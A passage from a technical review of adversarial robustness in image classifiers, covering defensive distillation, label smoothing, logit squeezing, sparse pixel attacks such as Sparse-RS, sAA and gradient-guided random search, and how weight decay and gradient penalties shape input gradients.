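The version of JSMA in the original test used the derivatives of the probabilities. Most of these were rounded to zero, so it had no basis for choosing pixels. The version that uses logits also fails on distilled networks, but for a different reason. It treats a change of 10 in any logit as equally important, even if the class's probability stays near zero either way. It may therefore reject a pixel that raises the target class's logit by 10 because the pixel also raises a very unlikely class's logit by 15. According to Carlini and Wagner, JSMA has this flaw on ordinary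 networks too, but it is worse on distilled networks because their logits are a hundred times as large.

Papernot and colleagues had assumed that existing attacks were close to optimal for any network, and they saw no clear way for an attacker to exploit knowledge of the defence. An attacker could do so by dividing the logits by a constant. The first test measured whether one greedy algorithm could still find adversarial examples with its original settings. It compared the right networks at the same budget, but the attack was much weaker on the distilled one.

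Gradient-free attacks can also have this problem. A random search that uses only the probabilities would get exactly 1 and 0 until a change happened to bring the image close to the boundary, so it needs the logits as well. A simple check is to multiply all the logits by a positive constant and repeat the attack. This does not change the predicted labels, so if the attack's success rate changes, at least one of the two results depends on how the attack handles scale.

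The same check is useful for weight decay, because a network trained without weight decay usually has larger logits. An attack that uses probabilities could stall on that network, which would make weight decay look less effective than it is. Tanay and Griffin avoided a related problem by rescaling the outputs of their two LeNets to the same median confidence.

Carlini and Wagner also used a test that needs no gradients from the defended network. They built images that an ordinary MNIST network misclassified with high confidence, then gave them to a distilled network. When that confidence was high enough, the distilled network misclassified all of them too. These were L2 attacks, but the same approach applies to sparse ones.

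In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported that distillation also works against FGSM, a dense attack. Carlini and Wagner found that distillation still worked against FGSM after they divided the logits by $T$, but they could not explain why. Their own L-infinity attack nevertheless succeeded on every image.

### Label smoothing and logit squeezing

Distillation gets its soft labels from a trained network. Label smoothing uses the same softened target for every image of a class. With $n$ classes and strength $\alpha$, the target is $1-\alpha+\alpha/n$ for the correct class and $\alpha/n$ for each of the others. With ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling as the correct logit pulls away from the rest. With smoothed labels, it is lowest when the gap between them is

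$$\log\!\left(1+\frac{n(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}\right).$$

For ten classes, this is 4.5 at $\alpha=0.1$ and 0.42 at $\alpha=0.95$. A network that is more confident than this has a higher loss.

Logit squeezing adds the term $\beta\|z\|$ to the loss, where $\|z\|$ is the square root of the sum of all squared logits in a batch of images. This term penalises large logits regardless of the label.

Weight decay also limits the logits in a network without biases or normalisation, such as the small CIFAR-10 network, because smaller weights produce smaller logits. Batch normalisation removes this effect for most layers by rescaling a layer's output to a standard spread, which cancels the size of the weights just before it.

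Smaller logits, like smaller weights, do not make a network more robust by themselves. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, estimate the L-infinity change needed to turn one class into another from the gap $g(x)$ between their two logits:

$$\varepsilon\approx\frac{g(x)}{\|\nabla g(x)\|_1}.$$

Halving all the logits halves both the gap and its gradient, so the estimate stays the same. A penalty helps only if it shrinks the gradients by a larger factor than the gap. For a sparse attack, the few largest gradient entries would matter, as they do for a linear classifier, rather than the sum of all the entries.

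The distillation paper includes an L0 test of label smoothing. Papernot and colleagues trained their MNIST network with a target of 0.9 for the correct digit and 0.01 for each of the others. JSMA still succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 95.89% for the undefended network. This small improvement under a weak attack could come from real robustness or from mild masking. Galloway and colleagues also used label smoothing, but in both versions of their small CIFAR-10 networks, so their results can't be used to measure its effect.

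### Claims to replace adversarial training

Most of the evidence on logit squeezing and label smoothing concerns dense attacks. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) introduced logit squeezing in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They also reported that a related penalty, which encourages similar logits for pairs of clean images, was competitive with adversarial training on two datasets. Goibert (2019) reported in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* that label smoothing generally improved both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, including against FGSM.

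Shafahi and colleagues went furthest, presenting the two methods as possible replacements for adversarial training. Neither worked alone. On MNIST, label smoothing at $\alpha=0.2$ gave 0% robust accuracy under PGD with an L-infinity limit of 0.3, and training with Gaussian noise but no smoothing gave about 12%. Combining smoothing and noise gave 77%, well below the 93% of an adversarially trained network. Noise probably helps because without it the penalties act only on the training images, and attacked images lie slightly outside that set.

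On CIFAR-10, a noise-trained WideResNet with logit squeezing had 92.7% clean accuracy and 52.6% robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% and 45.8%. The network with logit squeezing was also much faster to train.

A stronger attack removed the advantage. When the attack was extended from 20 steps to 1,000, the robust accuracy of a similar squeezed network fell from 52.3% to 40.9%. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that the network is less robust than the adversarially trained one under the longer attack, but they also write that more steps do not substantially affect accuracy. The drop of about 11 points is substantial because it exceeds the claimed lead of about seven.

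They had checked for masking by letting the attack make changes of any size, which brought accuracy down to 0%. Galloway and colleagues recommend the same check. It can expose an attack that is completely broken, but an attack that succeeds with no size limit can still search badly within a small one. Here the network passed the check, and its robust accuracy at 8/255 was still overstated.

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues had already found a much larger drop for logit squeezing in networks they trained themselves, also with Gaussian noise. They tried many step sizes and numbers of steps, then restarted PGD from up to 10,000 random points on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. The L-infinity limits were 0.3 for MNIST and 16/255 for CIFAR-10.

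| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, default PGD | Robust accuracy, strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 98.8% | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 98.9% | 95.2% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 81.7% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 65.7% | 16.0% | 6.7% |

On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing appeared more robust than adversarial training under the default attack but less robust under the strongest one. Logit squeezing had distorted the loss around each image, rather than making the gradients vanish as distillation does, and this left many small peaks where PGD could get stuck. Starting from more points made PGD more likely to avoid them.

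An attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs did better than default PGD, leaving 54.1% accuracy on MNIST and 13.6% on CIFAR-10. Such a result is a typical sign of gradient masking, but the attack was still far from the worst case. These tests predate Shafahi and colleagues' work and used weaker penalties, so they do not establish how robust the later networks were.

*Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested label smoothing in various settings and similarly concluded that it generally gives no "real robustness or stable robustness". Larger attack steps, restarts and different starting points broke the smoothed networks.

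Neither Shafahi and colleagues nor Mosbach and colleagues ran an L0 attack, so their results do not show how well logit squeezing protects against changes to a few pixels. Its failures under dense attacks remove the main reason to expect it to work against sparse ones, though they do not prove that it would fail.

Researchers have since used soft labels in adversarial training. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) found that the loss surface is more uneven in adversarial training against sparse attacks than against dense ones, which makes training with fast one-step attacks unreliable. The paper smooths that surface by combining soft labels with a loss that balances clean and robust accuracy. The soft labels make the training attacks more useful, but the protection still depends on training with those attacks.

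## Ordinarily trained networks under the strongest sparse attacks

A standard CIFAR-10 network classifies almost no images correctly when an attacker can change ten of each image's 1,024 pixels. People usually train such networks with some weight decay, so this result is evidence of how well an ordinary amount of regularisation protects them. Measuring this vulnerability requires stronger attacks than the random swaps and JSMA that Galloway and colleagues ran in 2018.

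### Random search with Sparse-RS

The simplest of the strong attacks uses no gradients. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, describe a search that only needs the network's class scores. With a pixel budget of $k$, it works as follows:

1. Pick $k$ pixels at random and set each of their colour values to 0 or 1, also at random.
2. Restore some of these pixels to their original colours, and give the same number of new pixels random extreme colours.
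3. Keep this swap if it lowers the margin. Otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the network mislabels the image or the query limit runs out, swapping fewer pixels at a time as the search goes on.

The attack always changes as many pixels as its budget allows and uses extreme colours, because larger changes should cause a misclassification sooner. Early swaps replace many pixels at once and make fast progress, while later ones refine a nearly successful attack.

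Croce and colleagues tested Sparse-RS on two ordinarily trained ImageNet networks, VGG-16-BN and ResNet-50, with a budget of 50 pixels, or 0.1% of the image. The table shows robust accuracy, converted from their error rates. PGD0 and CornerSearch are earlier attacks by Croce and Hein. PGD0 takes a dense gradient step and keeps only the $k$ most useful pixels, while CornerSearch starts by trying extreme colours one pixel at a time.

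| Attack | Knowledge of the network | VGG-16-BN | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA variant | white-box | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| CornerSearch | black-box, 600,000 queries | 18.0% | 28.0% |
| PGD0 | white-box | 13.0% | 18.8% |
| Sparse-RS | black-box, 10,000 queries | 1.8% | 4.2% |

The CornerSearch figures come from 100 images and the others from 500, but the differences are far too large for that to matter. The JSMA row is the most relevant to the 2018 claim. This variant follows the gradient of the loss instead of the derivatives of each class, so it is not exactly the attack that Galloway and colleagues used. Still, anyone who relied on it would have estimated the robust accuracy of two undefended networks at nearly 60%, when the true value is below 5%.

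The JSMA variant also became more effective when Croce and colleagues replaced the exact gradient with an estimate from queries, with robust accuracy falling to 50.4% and 55.2%. More accurate gradients evidently do not guarantee a better choice of pixels.

### sPGD and the sAA ensemble

Zhong and Liu's sparse projected gradient descent (sPGD) uses the gradient to choose both the pixels and their colours. It writes the change to the image as $\delta=p\odot m$, where $p$ holds a colour change for every pixel and $m$ is 1 for the $k$ selected pixels and 0 for the rest. Gradient steps cannot move a value gradually from 0 to 1 if only those two values are allowed, so the attack keeps a continuous score for each pixel and derives $m$ from the scores. Each iteration has four steps:

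1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current attacked image.
2. Move the colour changes in $p$ by 0.25 in the direction that raises the loss, and cut them back to the valid range.
3. Move the pixel scores along their own gradient and select the $k$ pixels with the highest scores.
4. If the selection has stayed the same for three iterations, replace the scores with random ones.

There are two versions. The projected version updates the colours of only the selected pixels, which refines the current attack. The unprojected version updates the colours of all pixels, so a pixel that enters the selection later already has a promising colour. Zhong and Liu found that neither version is always better.

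In a test on one adversarially trained network, the random restarts in step 4 lowered measured robust accuracy from 33.9% to 18.1%. Without restarts, the pixel selection gets stuck, because small changes in the scores usually don't change the ranking of the pixels.

Sparse-AutoAttack (sAA) runs the unprojected version, then the projected version, then Sparse-RS, for up to 10,000 iterations each. It stops attacking an image as soon as one of them succeeds. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, an image that survives all three attacks requires the equivalent of 70,000 forward passes.

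### How wrong a gradient can be about one pixel

sPGD and Sparse-RS fail on different images, and *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* traces part of the difference to the size of a whole-pixel change. Let $g_i$ be the derivative of the margin with respect to the colour values of pixel $i$, and let $v$ be the change in those values. The gradient predicts that the margin will change by $\langle g_i,v\rangle$. If the image has $C$ colour channels, the actual change $\Delta m$ satisfies

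$$\big|\Delta m-\langle g_i,v\rangle\big|\ \le\ \frac{\lambda_i C}{2}.$$

Here $\lambda_i$ limits how fast the derivative changes, so moving the pixel's colour by a distance $s$ changes the derivative by at most $\lambda_i s$.

The proof follows the pixel from its old colour to its new one. After a fraction $t$ of the way, the derivative has changed by at most $\lambda_i t\|v\|_2$, so the prediction error grows by at most $\lambda_i t\|v\|_2^2$ per unit of $t$. Integrating from $t=0$ to $t=1$ gives a total error of at most $\lambda_i\|v\|_2^2/2$. No channel can change by more than 1, so $\|v\|_2^2$ is at most $C$.

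For a colour image, the error can therefore be as large as $1.5\lambda_i$, and a predicted fall in the margin is certain to be real only if it is larger than that. Dense attacks change each pixel less, which makes the error bound smaller relative to the predicted effect. If all three channels move by 8/255 instead of 1, the predicted effect is 32 times smaller, but the error bound is about 1,000 times smaller. The error can therefore be 32 times as large, relative to the predicted effect, for a full change as for a dense one.

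The bound shows how gradients can fail, but not how often. The preprint does not estimate $\lambda_i$, and the bound's assumption holds only piecewise for common networks, because their gradients jump at certain inputs. The preprint therefore also compares the gradients' predictions directly with the actual changes, using images that had survived almost 1,000 steps of a search. For adding a pixel, the correlation between the two was −0.09 on a standard CIFAR-10 network and −0.21 on a standard ImageNet network, so larger predicted changes did not tend to mean larger actual changes.

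The signs of the gradient were somewhat better. A pixel has eight extreme colours, and the one indicated by the signs was the most damaging in 23% of cases on the CIFAR-10 network and 21% on the ImageNet network, compared with 12.5% by chance. These figures probably understate how useful gradients are over a whole attack, because the easier images had already dropped out. On the CIFAR-10 network, gradient-guided swaps lowered the loss 1.8 times as often as random ones just before step 100, but no more often just before step 1,000.

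### Keeping only the improvements

Sparse-RS works without gradients because it rejects bad swaps. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* illustrates this with a simplified image of 1,024 pixels, 50 of which help the attacker. The attacker can select 20 pixels but does not know which ones help. Each helpful pixel selected lowers the margin by the same amount, and the attack succeeds once ten are selected.

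Suppose that the attacker keeps every new selection, whether or not it is an improvement. The chance that a given selection contains at least ten helpful pixels is at most

$$\binom{20}{10}\left(\frac{50}{1024}\right)^{10}\approx1.4\times10^{-8},$$

or about one success in 70 million steps. This is a generous estimate, and computing the probability exactly gives roughly one in 250 million.

Now suppose that the attacker swaps one pixel at a time and keeps a swap only if the margin falls. With $j$ helpful pixels already selected, the swap must remove one of the $20-j$ unhelpful pixels and add one of the $50-j$ helpful ones still outside. This happens with probability

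$$\frac{20-j}{20}\cdot\frac{50-j}{1004}.$$

On average, finding the first helpful pixel takes about 20 steps, finding the tenth takes about 45, and finding all ten takes about 300. Both attackers choose pixels blindly, so the whole difference between them comes from the rule for keeping swaps.

In real networks, the effects of single pixels add up fairly well, though not exactly. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, the combined effect of removing one pixel and adding another had a correlation of 0.95 with the sum of their separate effects.

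sPGD keeps every step. It isn't blind, so the example exaggerates its problem, but a misleading gradient can lead it away from a nearly successful attack and nothing brings it back. The restarts only give it another try.

### Gradient-guided random search

Gradient-guided random search (GRS), the new attack in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, combines the two approaches. It uses the gradient to choose swaps and the network's actual margin to accept or reject them. Starting from $k$ random pixels with random colours, it repeats these steps:

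1. For every unchanged pixel, use the gradient to predict how far the margin would fall if each channel moved to its more damaging extreme.
2. For every changed pixel, use the gradient to estimate how much it currently contributes to the attack.
3. Draw pixels to add, favouring large predicted falls, and the same number of pixels to remove, favouring small contributions.
4. Set the new pixels to the extreme colours that the signs of the gradient favour.
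5. Run the network on the result and keep the swap only if the margin is lower than before.

The draws in step 3 follow the gradient more closely when it is more reliable. A pixel's chance of selection is proportional to $e^{z/T}$, where $z$ is its score in standard deviations from the mean. For additions, $T$ is 4, so a score two standard deviations above the mean makes a pixel only 1.6 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. For removals, $T$ is 1, and the same score makes it 7.4 times as likely.

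This matches the measurements on the standard ImageNet network. The ranking of pixels already in place correlated at 0.43 with their true contributions, while the ranking of pixels to add correlated at −0.17 with their true effects. GRS also does not propose a pixel again until it has accepted another swap, because it would otherwise keep returning to the few pixels with the largest gradients.

Most of GRS's strength comes from the rule in step 5. When GRS accepted every swap instead, the robust accuracy it measured rose from 6.0% to 17.5% on the standard CIFAR-10 network at 5 pixels, and from 3.3% to 27.3% on the standard ImageNet network at 50 pixels. The networks were unchanged, so the higher figures reflect only a worse search.

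### Counting colour values with σ-zero

Cinà and colleagues approach the problem from the other side. Their attack, σ-zero, has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest number of colour values that changes the label. The number of non-zero changes is useless for gradient descent, because it stays constant or jumps, so they replace it with

$$\hat\ell_0(\delta)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma},\qquad \sigma=0.001.$$

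A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 in this sum, a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09, and no change counts as zero. The attack divides the sum by the number of colour values $d$, adds a loss that is zero only when the network is wrong, and minimises the total.

After each gradient step, σ-zero sets every change smaller than a threshold to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3. It rises while the network misclassifies the image, to remove more changes, and falls while the label is right, so that the attack can recover. The attack returns the misclassified image with the fewest changes.

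For half of the images tested on a standard ImageNet ResNet-18, σ-zero needed to change at most five of the 150,528 colour values. Images that the network already got wrong count as needing no changes. When allowed to change up to 100 values, σ-zero succeeded on 99.7% of images, compared with 95.4% for the better version of sPGD and 89.3% for Sparse-RS.

This ranking does not carry over to pixel budgets. On a standard CIFAR-10 network at 5 pixels, the GRS preprint reports 26.7% robust accuracy under σ-zero and 5.7% under sAA. One likely reason is that σ-zero minimises the number of changed colour values, so changing three values in one pixel counts the same as changing one value in each of three pixels, even though the second uses three times as much of a pixel budget. Cinà and colleagues also used less computation, giving σ-zero and sPGD 1,000 iterations and Sparse-RS 2,000 queries, whereas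 sAA gives each of its attacks 10,000. Their tests show that σ-zero is very efficient under a colour-value budget, but it is a poor substitute for sAA under a pixel budget, especially on small images.

### Robust accuracy at each budget

The table gives the robust accuracy of the two standard networks in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*. The CIFAR-10 network is a PreAct ResNet-18, a slightly rearranged version of the 18-layer ResNet, and the ImageNet network is a ResNet-50. The sPGD column shows results for the stronger of that attack's two versions. The GRS results at 3 and 8 pixels come from a preliminary version of that attack.

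| Network | Pixel budget | Share of pixels | sPGD | Sparse-RS | sAA | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 0.3% | 27.6% | 22.0% | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.5% | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | 20 | 0.04% | 23.9% | 20.0% | 17.6% | 17.2% |
| ImageNet | 50 | 0.1% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
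| ImageNet | 100 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% |

With three pixels changed, the CIFAR-10 network misclassified nearly four in five images. Attacks on the ImageNet network needed more pixels, but these made up a much smaller share of the image.

GRS and sAA are about equally strong on these networks. Of 2,000 CIFAR-10 images attacked at 5 pixels, GRS broke 14 that sAA missed and sAA broke 20 that GRS missed, a difference well within chance. The difference was significant only at 100 pixels on ImageNet, where sAA was stronger. GRS uses less than half as much computation as sAA, though its designers had tuned some of its settings on the same CIFAR-10 network with different images.

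Counting an image as broken if either attack breaks it lowers robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 5.0% at 5 pixels. On ImageNet, it lowers robust accuracy to 15.0% at 20 pixels and 2.0% at 50 pixels. These values are still upper bounds, and running the preliminary version of GRS from two random starts lowered the CIFAR-10 figure to 4.6%.

Zhong and Liu found the same collapse in a network they trained themselves. Their ordinary ResNet-18 had 93.9% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but its robust accuracy under sAA over the whole test set was 0.5% at 10 pixels and 0.0% at 15 and 20. The accuracy of a network for a 100-class subset of ImageNet fell from 83.0% to 0.0% at 200 pixels, or 0.4% of the image.

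Ordinary training did no better on traffic signs, which are an easier task. An ordinary network had 99.9% clean accuracy on German road signs, but only 0.3% robust accuracy when an attack could change 600 pixels, or 1.2% of the image. Sparse-RS alone would have left robust accuracy at 18.0%, because random swaps are slow to find good combinations in such a large search space.

Sparse attacks also work when the changed pixels are clustered together. When Zhong and Liu allowed changes only within a single 5 × 5 patch, which resembles a sticker or a spot of dirt more closely than scattered pixels do, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 1.7%.

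Zhong and Liu's best network with sparse adversarial training kept 61.7% accuracy under the same 20-pixel attack, so failure at this budget is avoidable.

### The same networks under weaker attacks

Weaker attacks would have given a very different impression. The table compares sAA with three other attacks from the preprint on the two standard networks. GreedyPixel ranks the pixels once, by their gradients in the original image, then changes them one by one without revising the selection.

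| Attack | CIFAR-10, 5 pixels | CIFAR-10, 10 pixels | ImageNet, 50 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GreedyPixel | 61.1% | 36.8% | 42.2% |
| σ-zero | 26.7% | 3.2% | 5.7% |
| PGD0 | 23.5% | 6.2% | 48.2% |
| sAA | 5.7% | 0.1% | 2.6% |

Zhong and Liu report a similar spread for their ordinary ResNet-18. Under SparseFool, which approximates the boundary between the classes by a flat surface, the network had a robust accuracy of 40.6% at 10 pixels and 17.5% at 20. The comparison puts SparseFool at a disadvantage because the attack isn't designed for a fixed pixel budget, and Zhong and Liu had to reduce its changes afterwards to fit one. But a defender using SparseFool to measure robust accuracy at 10 pixels would have to do the same.

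A network with strong weight decay that scored 40% in this test would therefore have done no better than an ordinary one.

JSMA, like GreedyPixel, never undoes a change. With a budget of 1% of the features, it reached its target label in only about 27% of attempts on Galloway and colleagues' small network. Many of the other attempts may have failed because the search missed changes that would have worked.

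### What this implies for weight decay

The GRS preprint does not give the weight decay, data augmentation or clean accuracy of its two standard networks. Zhong and Liu list a weight decay of $5\times10^{-4}$ for adversarial training but give no separate settings for their ordinary network. CIFAR-10 ResNets are routinely trained with weight decay of about this strength and with random cropping and mirroring of the training images, so the ordinary networks very probably had both weight decay and augmentation. They also had batch normalisation, which is part of the ResNet design.

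If so, the usual regularisation does not prevent near-total failure when an attack can change 10 pixels on CIFAR-10 or 100 on ImageNet. Weight decay may still have some effect, but these experiments can't isolate it because none includes a matching network trained without weight decay.

The results do limit how large that contribution can be. A network without weight decay cannot have a robust accuracy below zero, so the benefit of weight decay can't exceed the robust accuracy of the network that has it. Apart from sampling error, the most that weight decay could have added to the standard CIFAR-10 network is:

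- 20.6 percentage points at 3 pixels
- 5.7 points at 5 pixels
- 0.1 points at 10 pixels

These are upper bounds, and the true benefit may be much smaller or even negative. They also apply only to the amount of weight decay used for this network. A far stronger penalty, such as the 0.1 that Tanay and Griffin used for LeNet, could do more if a deep network could still learn with it.

None of the experiments above varies only the weight decay. Researchers have run such a sweep under a dense attack, but a published one that uses Sparse-RS, sAA or σ-zero is hard to find. A sweep under sparse attack would have to use small budgets. On CIFAR-10, budgets of one to five pixels could still show a difference between networks, but at 20 pixels all of them might score zero.

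Such a sweep would also have to allow for the larger logits of networks trained without weight decay, which could stall sPGD much as distillation stalled JSMA. sPGD stops updating its pixel scores when the norm of their gradient is below $2\times10^{-8}$. If the correct class's logit exceeds every other logit by 20, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the nearest rival's logit is only about $2\times10^{-9}$. Sparse-RS avoids this problem when it uses the margin, but Zhong and Liu run it with cross-entropy, so a fair sweep should include a Sparse-RS run with the margin.

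## What weight decay and gradient penalties do to the input gradient

The input gradient is indirect evidence we can use without a weight-decay sweep under a strong sparse attack. It shows which pixels most affect a network's output, at least for small changes. Researchers have measured how several regularisers alter this gradient, and a few have also run one-pixel attacks or JSMA on regularised networks.

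### The first-order gain from k pixels

Let $g_{ij}$ be the derivative of the margin with respect to channel $j$ of pixel $i$. Close to the original image, the margin behaves like a linear score with these derivatives as weights. Moving every channel of pixel $i$ to its more harmful extreme lowers that linear approximation by

$$a_i=\sum_{j=1}^{3}\max\big[\,g_{ij}x_{ij},\ -g_{ij}(1-x_{ij})\,\big].$$

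As with a linear classifier, the best choice is the $k$ pixels with the largest values. Writing these in descending order as $a_{(1)}\ge a_{(2)}\ge\dots$, the first-order gain of a $k$-pixel attack is

$$G_k(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}a_{(j)} .$$

The approximation predicts a successful attack when $G_k$ exceeds the margin. As with logit squeezing, a smaller gradient helps only if the margin doesn't shrink by the same factor.

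Suppose a grey-scale image has four pixels, each either black or white, whichever supports the correct class. The table compares three possible gradients.

| Absolute gradient | L2 norm | Gain, k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The first gradient, which is even, and the second, which is concentrated, have the same L2 norm, but changing one pixel can lower the margin twice as much with the concentrated gradient. If the margin is 0.8, that change flips the label only in the concentrated case. Changing two pixels has the same effect with either gradient, and changing three or more lowers the margin further with the even one. The third gradient is as concentrated as the second, but it is so small that it is safer than the even one however many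 pixels are changed.

A sparser gradient helps if training has removed the network's sensitivity to most pixels, but hurts if training has moved that sensitivity onto a few. For a given L2 norm, the worst gradient is spread evenly over exactly as many pixels as the attacker can change. With a norm of 1 and a budget of 20 pixels, this worst-case gradient gives a gain of $\sqrt{20}\approx4.5$, while a gradient spread evenly over 1,024 grey-scale pixels gives 0.625.

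All of this holds only to first order, and the error can be large when a whole pixel changes. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* calls the gradient's sign the most reliable first-order quantity at a single pixel. A penalty that only shrinks the gradient does not change its signs, so an attacker can still use them to find the more damaging colours.

### A weight-decay sweep on ResNet-18

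In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) measured the size and evenness of input gradients to explain why adversarially trained networks have sparser gradients. They varied weight decay to rule it out as the cause.

They trained ResNet-18 networks on clean CIFAR-10 images with different values of $\lambda$. They then measured robust accuracy under a dense attack, 20 steps of PGD with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. For evenness they used the Hoyer sparsity of the gradient, which for $d$ features is

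$$H(g)=\frac{\sqrt d-\|g\|_1/\|g\|_2}{\sqrt d-1}.$$

It is 0 when all entries have the same absolute value and 1 when only one entry is non-zero. It does not depend on the gradient's size, so the second and third gradients in the four-pixel example both score 1.

Weight decay alone gave no robustness to the attack and barely changed Hoyer sparsity. Dense L-infinity adversarial training raised both robustness and Hoyer sparsity and lowered the L1 norm of the gradient. Training against L2 attacks also affected robust accuracy and the L1 norm, but Hoyer sparsity stayed about the same or fell slightly.

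Lunk and colleagues plot the sweep but do not state its range of $\lambda$ or its accuracies in the text. They give Hoyer sparsity values for a smaller experiment with two-layer networks of 4,096 hidden units, trained to tell frogs from ships. Sparsity was about 0.12 both without weight decay and with it at $\lambda \approx 0.0003$. Adversarial training raised it to 0.20, and a close variant raised it to 0.22.

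These gradients are still very even. A score of 0.12 corresponds to a gradient spread equally over about 2,390 of the 3,072 colour values, and a score of 0.20 to one spread equally over about 1,980. A gradient confined to 20 pixels would score at least 0.88.

The paper's theory suggests why the two kinds of training differ. For two-layer networks, it proves that the adversarial variant approaches a classifier with the lowest possible error on clean data. Among such classifiers, it favours one that minimises

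$$\int\|\nabla f(x)\|_1\,d\mu(x)+\alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B},$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of the images and $[f]_{\mathcal B}$ is a measure of complexity that comes from weight decay. The first term comes from the L-infinity attack. For a linear classifier the whole expression is $\|w\|_1+\alpha\|w\|_2$, so the adversarial term favours weights on a few features and the decay term doesn't. Dense adversarial training had the same effect on the classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s.

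None of these experiments included an L0 attack, so they do not show how weight decay affects resistance to a few changed pixels. The dense result may also understate a small benefit, because PGD at 8/255 usually reduces an ordinarily trained network's accuracy to near zero whatever the value of $\lambda$. The small 2018 network with decay beat the matching network without it by a few points under dense attacks, but both were almost certainly adversarially trained, which left them enough accuracy to show a difference.

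### Weight decay under batch normalisation

Batch normalisation may be another reason why the results differ. ResNet-18 has it after its convolutional layers, and the small 2018 network had none. If $u$ is the output of a filter, batch normalisation replaces it with

$$\gamma\,\frac{u-\operatorname{mean}(u)}{\operatorname{std}(u)}+\beta ,$$

where the mean and standard deviation are taken over a batch of images and the network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Multiplying the filter's weights by a positive number $c$ multiplies $u$, its mean and its standard deviation by $c$, so the result stays the same, apart from a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid division by zero. The class scores, the margin and the input gradient stay the same too. Weight decay therefore can't reduce $G_k$ simply by shrinking these weights.

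It does change how the network trains. Since the loss $L$ is the same at $cw$ as at $w$, its gradient with respect to the weights satisfies

$$\nabla L(cw)=\frac1c\,\nabla L(w).$$

Halving the length of the weights doubles the size of each step, which makes the step four times as large relative to the weights. Shrinking the weights therefore has the same effect as raising the learning rate.

The loss does not change along the direction of the weights, so the gradient is perpendicular to them. In plain gradient descent, each gradient step therefore lengthens the weights slightly, while weight decay shortens them, and the two effects eventually balance. If the gradient at unit weight length has a steady size, each step then turns the weights by about $2\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$ radians, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay. Quadrupling either $\eta$ or $\lambda$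 doubles the turn.

Faster turning may lead training to a different classifier with a different input gradient. Galloway and colleagues proposed a separate scaling mechanism, in which small weights keep the scores small. In a ResNet, weight decay can still shrink the scores through the final layer, which has no normalisation after it, and through $\gamma$ if the penalty includes it. The 2018 results are therefore a poor guide to the effect of weight decay in a ResNet.

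But batch normalisation can't be the whole explanation. The two-layer networks that Lunk and colleagues trained on images of frogs and ships didn't use it, and weight decay left their gradients just as even.

### Penalties on the gradient itself

Other regularisers penalise the input gradient directly. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, compared three of them:

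- The input-gradient penalty, which Ross and Doshi-Velez had studied as a defence, adds up the squared derivatives of the cross-entropy loss with respect to every feature.
- The Jacobian penalty uses the derivatives of every class's logit instead of the loss. Its size is the Frobenius norm $\|J\|_F$, the square root of the sum of all the squared derivatives.
- The cross-Lipschitz penalty takes the difference between the gradients of each pair of logits and penalises its squared length.

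The argument for the Jacobian penalty concerns L2 distance. To first order, an attack on an image with margin $m$ must have a length of at least

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,\|J\|_F}.$$

Jakubovitz and Giryes trained each network normally, then added the Jacobian penalty in a second phase of training. They measured distances with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the class boundary by a flat surface and looks for a short L2 change. The table gives the average L2 length of these changes as a percentage of the image's L2 length.

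| Penalty | MNIST clean accuracy | MNIST distance | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.08% | 20.67% | 88.79% | 1.21% |
| Input gradient | 99.25% | 23.43% | 88.56% | 1.43% |
| Cross-Lipschitz | 98.64% | 29.03% | 88.91% | 2.08% |
| Jacobian | 98.44% | 34.24% | 89.16% | 3.42% |

On MNIST, the networks with the other two penalties trained with them throughout, which put those penalties at a slight disadvantage. Adding them only in a second phase raised the distances to 24.03% for the input-gradient penalty and 29.99% for the cross-Lipschitz penalty, with clean accuracies of 99.44% and 98.91%. The Jacobian penalty still gave the largest distance.

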